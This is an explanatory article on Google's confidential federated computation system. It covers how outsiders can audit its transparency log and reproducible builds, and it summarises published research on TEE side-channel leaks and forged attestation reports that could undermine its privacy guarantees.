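The experiments tried only one configuration per model, and none of the models had more than 10 million parameters. This is no larger than what the team considered practical to train on phones in 2024, when it put the ceiling at 10 to 20 million. Training on servers avoids the phone's memory limit, but Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs. Training must also finish before the decryption keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, that leaves 24 days for training.

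### When the data leaves the phone

The new training system and the Recorder system don't meet a condition that earlier definitions of "federated" shared, that raw data stays where it is. A widely used 2019 definition of federated learning required that each participant's raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and Ramage and Mazzocchi's 2020 definition of federated analytics also kept it on the device.

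*Federated Learning in Practice*, a 2024 paper by Daly, Ramage and colleagues, proposed a definition of federated learning in which a complete system should let participants keep "full control over their data", including which computations may use it and how thoroughly those computations must anonymise the results. The definition doesn't mention where data is stored.

Daly and colleagues argue that whether data stays on the phone was never a reliable guide to privacy. The updates that phones used to send could reveal private details, and a dishonest operator could analyse them before combining them. An encrypted upload that only published programs can open gives the operator less to look at, even though more data has left the phone. They also argue that the term "federated learning" never fully described a system's privacy, so people should judge each system by its specific protections. Phones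 also can't train very large models, so the old definition is of little use for much of current AI.

The objection is that a TEE leak would expose more under the new design. Under the old one, an attacker gets model updates, from which they may be able to infer something, whereas under the new one they get the training data of millions of people, held in one place. The 2024 paper acknowledges that TEE bugs and side channels could expose private data even when everything else works. It also still gives "sending only focused, minimal updates", as opposed to raw data, as an example of data minimisation, a practice the new training system has given up.

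The word "control" also overstates what phone owners have so far, which is mainly the ability to opt out. They can't be sure of withdrawing data they have already sent. The 2024 paper's goal was access that users could revoke immediately or that would expire soon, but the current system deletes keys on a best-effort schedule that outsiders can't verify.

Google is also developing a design that relies less on the processor. Gascón and Raykova combine cryptographic aggregation with TEEs, so the cryptography still hides individual contributions from Google. This works for counts and sums, but secure aggregation can't run Gemma over a transcript or do thousands of rounds of training. For those jobs, under the new definition, people lose more if the hardware fails but are much better protected against the operator. That trade is reasonable for someone who worries more about Google than about the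 chip, but a user who still thinks "federated" means their data stays on the phone wouldn't know they were making it.

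## What outsiders can verify and what they must trust

Sending raw data to Google's servers is easier to justify if outsiders can check what happens to it there. In March 2025 Van Overveldt and Ramage wrote that "all privacy-relevant server-side software is now inspectable", which they called a first. They added that third parties could discover any subversion of the system's privacy properties, accidental or malicious. Both claims depend on the TEEs working correctly, and the first does not cover software on the phones.

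"Inspectable" means only that someone could check the software. Google published a step-by-step guide and invited outside researchers to test its claims, but nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the analytics system. The closest is a review of Private AI Compute, a Google cloud service that runs AI models for phones and, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), collects its usage statistics through confidential federated computation. Google commissioned the review, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). But NCC Group excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps, and did not list the analytics system among the components it examined.

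*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of the published analytics code for hardware leaks. Six of the paper's seven authors had Google affiliations, so this wasn't an independent audit, though the findings were unflattering.

### How an outsider would check

An auditor who wants to confirm the limit Google reports for finding new Gboard words, ε = ln 3 per device per week, can start with Rekor, a public transparency log run by an independent non-profit. The log is append-only, so anyone can detect if an entry is later removed or altered. Google signs each version of the key service and each access policy that phones may accept, and publishes the signatures there. The auditor can list all of these versions and policies by searching for entries made with Google's signing key, without access to anyone's phone.

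Each entry identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor finds and reads the policy that matches the hash. For the Gboard job, the policy should list the programs for both processing stages by hash and set their privacy and use limits.

An auditor can't tell what a program does from its hash, so they have to connect the hash to readable source code. Compiling the same code on two computers often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the auditor can compile Google's published code and compare the hash of the result with the one in the policy. If the hashes match, the auditor knows which source code the approved program came from. The auditor has to check the key service, its operating system and its firmware in the same way.

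Then the auditor has to read the code to confirm that the key service and the processing programs enforce the policy and apply DP correctly. If they do, and the policy caps ε at ln 3, the auditor has confirmed the limit for one upload. The "per week" part still depends on the phone following its upload schedule.

Eichner and colleagues say that a single expert could fully audit the firmware at the bottom of the system. But Google Parfait runs the key service on a version of the platform that includes the Linux kernel and other standard Linux software, and few auditors would read all of that code. Eichner and colleagues argue that widely studied code such as Linux may still be easier to verify than a smaller custom kernel that hardly anyone has examined.

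It is also unclear how smoothly the build step works. Cheu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that anyone could reproduce the key service and processing programs from open-source code. In February 2026, Google Parfait's documentation still listed a verifiable link between programs and their source as an "eventual goal". The page also points to instructions for tracing log entries to reproducible builds, so the wording may be out of date. An auditor would have to try the build to find out.

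### Why phones require a public record

When a phone relies only on a list of approved hashes, its own system log records what it accepted, and the owner can examine that log. The log is useful evidence about that phone but not about any other. Google could send a strict policy to researchers' phones and a weaker one to a journalist's phone, and the researchers would not see the difference. To rule this out, they would, in the worst case, have to examine every phone that might contribute data.

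To prevent this, phones now require an inclusion proof for both the key service and the policy. An inclusion proof is a signed statement from the log's operator that an entry is in the public log. Google could still send the journalist a weaker policy, but it would first have to publish it where anyone could find it, and couldn't quietly remove it afterwards.

The phone relies on the signature and doesn't contact the log. Google doesn't run the log, which matters because a phone could accept a proof for an entry the public can't see if Rekor's operator colluded with Google or someone stole Rekor's signing key.

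A public record also doesn't stop Google from approving a bad policy. Outsiders might notice the policy only after Google had processed the data, or never if nobody was watching. Eichner and colleagues' design lets phones require several parties, including an independent auditor, to sign a program before the phones trust it. As of March 2025, Google's production system didn't use this option. An outside signer would be a substantial improvement because it could stop a bad policy before anyone's data was at risk.

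### The code in Parfait

Most of the code for this check is in Parfait, Google's GitHub organisation for private AI. Kiddon and Eruvbetine introduced it in January 2025 in *Parfait*. The name stands for "private aggregation & retrieval, federated, analytics, inference, & training". More than 100 people have contributed to its repositories, and Ramage and Brendan McMahan steer the research programme behind them. Google has used the code in Gboard, Google Maps and Android's Private Compute Core.

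| Repository | What it supplies | Use in the check |
|---|---|---|
| confidential-federated-compute | The key service and the programs that process uploads | The main code to build and read |
| trusted-computations-platform and raft-rs | Replicated records protected against rollback | Checking that an operator can't erase past use |
| tensorflow-federated | Learning and analytics algorithms, including DP sums | Checking contribution limits, noise and thresholds |
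| federated-compute | Android client code | Checking what a phone should verify before uploading |

Parfait also includes a language for writing federated algorithms and a library for preparing datasets, which matter more to researchers than to auditors. Auditors also need Project Oak, a project outside Parfait that supplies the firmware, the operating system and the library that checks attestation reports.

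### Whether Google was first

Eichner and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their system is the first to make the server-side privacy of federated computations externally verifiable. They name ElephantDP as the closest earlier work because it also ran DP queries in a TEE with a verifiable privacy budget, though for a single data owner instead of many phones. Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, also used TEEs but, they say, offered no external verifiability.

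Srinivas and colleagues described Meta's analytics system in December 2024, after the first version of Google's paper. Before a phone sends any data, it checks an attestation report from an Intel TEE, compares the program's hash with a published one, and confirms the settings. The phone can also reject a query whose privacy settings are too weak. Meta tested the system on nearly 100 million Android phones.

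Meta's system should be easier to audit in one respect, because its TEE program only adds up values, adds noise where needed and removes small groups, while Google's pipelines can include a database engine or a language model. But Srinivas and colleagues say only that the code would "ideally" be fully open source, and they don't describe a public log. Zhang and colleagues note that Meta's paper doesn't make any code available. Outsiders need the code to tell what a published hash refers to, and a log to tell whether every phone received the same program.

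Google's claim is therefore correct if "verifiable" means that the public can check, not just the phones. But the first version of Google's paper had no section on the transparency log. The team added it in March 2025, three months after Meta's paper.

### What the check doesn't cover

An auditor can confirm the privacy limit without learning what question Google is asking. Differential privacy protects each person even if secret code transforms their data first, so Cheu and colleagues leave the processing of each upload out of the access policy. In the Recorder system, for example, Google supplies Gemma's instructions and model weights when the program runs.

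The auditor can confirm that ε is 1 but not that Gemma is sorting recordings into meetings, reminders and notes. Google could instead use Gemma to find out how many recordings mention a strike or an illness. The noise added for differential privacy would limit what Google learned about any one person, but Google would still learn roughly how common the subject was. Differential privacy therefore gives little protection to people who object to the question itself. Publishing Gemma's instructions would largely solve this, though companies may want to keep some instructions secret.

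The policy also omits the limits on how much each upload may contribute, but this omission matters less because the published program adjusts the noise to whatever limits it uses.

Outsiders also can't verify when Google deletes data. The key service is supposed to erase its decryption keys on an expiry date, but a TEE has no trustworthy clock and has to get the time from the operator. The phone provides some protection by refusing a key that has expired or whose start date is in the future. But after the upload, a dishonest operator could slow the clock to half speed, for example, so that a key meant to expire after 30 days would last for 60.

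The access policy would still apply to the data. Eichner and colleagues suggest getting signed times from several outside servers through a system called Roughtime, but Roughtime had few servers and might not be able to handle the volume of requests.

The largest gap in what outsiders can verify is on the phone. Google publishes the code that checks attestation reports and encrypts uploads, but that code runs inside apps that may be proprietary. Eichner and colleagues add that TEEs aren't widely available on phones and that other companies may build the apps in ways that outsiders can't reproduce. An app that skipped the checks, or sent a second copy of the data elsewhere, would defeat the design without any change to the servers. Researchers can look for this on phones they control, but they can't verify an app on someone else's phone the way a phone verifies the key service.

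### What leaks from a working TEE

Even when a program's memory is encrypted, the machine's operator can still observe side channels, such as which parts of memory the program uses and when. AMD, Intel and Arm exclude several of these side channels from the guarantees they make for their TEEs, so a chip can work as specified and still reveal private information.

Zhang and colleagues measured such leaks on AMD chips with SEV-SNP, the same TEE technology that Google uses for Gboard. One of their three test cases was the published code for finding common items, which Google had deployed to find new words. They ran it on two sets of web addresses that differed in one entry, and its memory use differed visibly between the two, both when it counted the addresses and when it added noise and removed rare ones.

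They ran more detailed tests on a smaller program that uses the same method, and argue that any attack on it would also work on the full code. In one test, the attacker knew that a person had visited one of two sites but not which. Guessing would be right half the time, but by adding fake inputs and observing the program's memory use, the attacker identified the site essentially every time.

A harder test used 1,000 popular sites, 301 of which had addresses that might suggest a visitor's country or language. The attacker could always tell whether the person's site was one of the 301. When it was, the attacker's chance of identifying the exact site rose 44% of the way from the best blind guess to certainty.

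These results weaken the privacy guarantee of ε = ln 3 that Google reports. The noise protects the published result, but an operator who watches the program run can learn about the data before the program adds noise, so ε = ln 3 no longer limits what that operator can learn.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at a strict setting, so that one real entry would make little visible difference. This worked well for the stage that adds noise, but the person's data still leaked from the counting stage. They left a fuller defence to future work.

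Their other two test cases were private database lookups in Project Oak and functions written by outside companies for Privacy Sandbox, Google's advertising project. In the first, they could tell some lookups apart despite protections designed to hide them. In the second, a malicious function secretly sent data to the machine's operator at 497 kilobits per second, fast enough to send a 3,000-character transcript in about a twentieth of a second.

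Zhang and colleagues' result is a bad sign for the secret per-person code in Google's analytics system, though they didn't test that code. The DP argument assumes that such code can affect only its official output. Code that signals through its memory use violates that assumption, and outsiders can't read the secret code to check whether it does this. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary components probably make side-channel attacks more effective.

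The attacks are limited in practice because the operator has to get a particular person's upload onto a machine it is watching. Zhang and colleagues say an independent relay that hides the sender could make this difficult. The maintainers of all three projects acknowledged the problem and said they were strengthening their protections. Some of the same researchers have since worked on defences for Google's system, in the 2026 paper by Bell-Clark and colleagues.

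Intel's chips have similar problems. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of a machine using Intel TDX could infer what users had typed to a LLaMA language model by monitoring the model's memory use. Cheu and colleagues planned to use TDX, a TEE technology, for larger language models. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test Google's Recorder system, which ran Gemma on AMD chips. But a similar leak there would expose words from the transcript itself, and adding noise to the topic counts wouldn't prevent that.

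### When the attestation report is false

A side channel exposes data while the right program is running. If someone can forge attestation reports, phones can't verify that the right program is running.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They found that someone with full control of a server could use software alone to extract the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys. The attacker could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. This defeats AMD's protection against outdated firmware, which depends on the report showing the version actually running.

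In confidential federated computation, an operator with the signing key could produce a report describing an approved key service while keeping the decryption keys for itself. A phone that trusted Milan chips would accept the report and upload its data. The transparency log wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the report would describe software that was in the log.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage of the attack as a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on modern firmware. AMD also told Shen and Qin that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. That may reassure a company that keeps its own servers updated, but it is much less reassuring for phone users, because the server operator may have installed old firmware on purpose and forged a report to hide it.

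Shen and Qin recommend protecting the stored secret in hardware or deriving the keys partly from the firmware's actual contents. Phones could also refuse reports from Milan chips. The study doesn't show that Google's deployment was vulnerable, because Google's 2025 announcement names SEV-SNP, which later AMD processors also support.

### Adding cryptography to the hardware

Google's researchers were open about these risks. The 2024 threat model excludes them, and Van Overveldt and Ramage mention side-channel attacks in their announcement. But the claim that third parties could discover any subversion is too broad without these exceptions. Outsiders can discover a bad program or policy in the public log, but they have no comparable way to discover that an operator has watched a program's memory use or forged a report.

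Eichner and colleagues proposed combining TEEs with cryptography to reduce dependence on any one chip. Several TEEs would each hold only part of the information, so an attacker would have to break into more than one. The TEEs could also come from different manufacturers and run in data centres with different operators.

In May 2026 Gascón and Raykova announced a system that puts the broader idea into practice. They thank Ramage, among others, for leadership, but he isn't an author. His connection to the approach is clearer in the 2024 paper, which he co-wrote.

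Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already includes DP noise. The server's part runs in a TEE, so phones can check that it follows the published protocol. Even if the TEE leaks, individual values should stay hidden because the server never decrypts them. Unlike in the older protocol, most phones can disconnect after sending their message.

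The announcement doesn't explain how the system would stop an operator from filling a committee with fake phones. If that problem has a good solution, the system is the strongest response so far to the hardware attacks, at least for counts and sums. Google planned to use it first with SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content, to measure how well its detection tools work.
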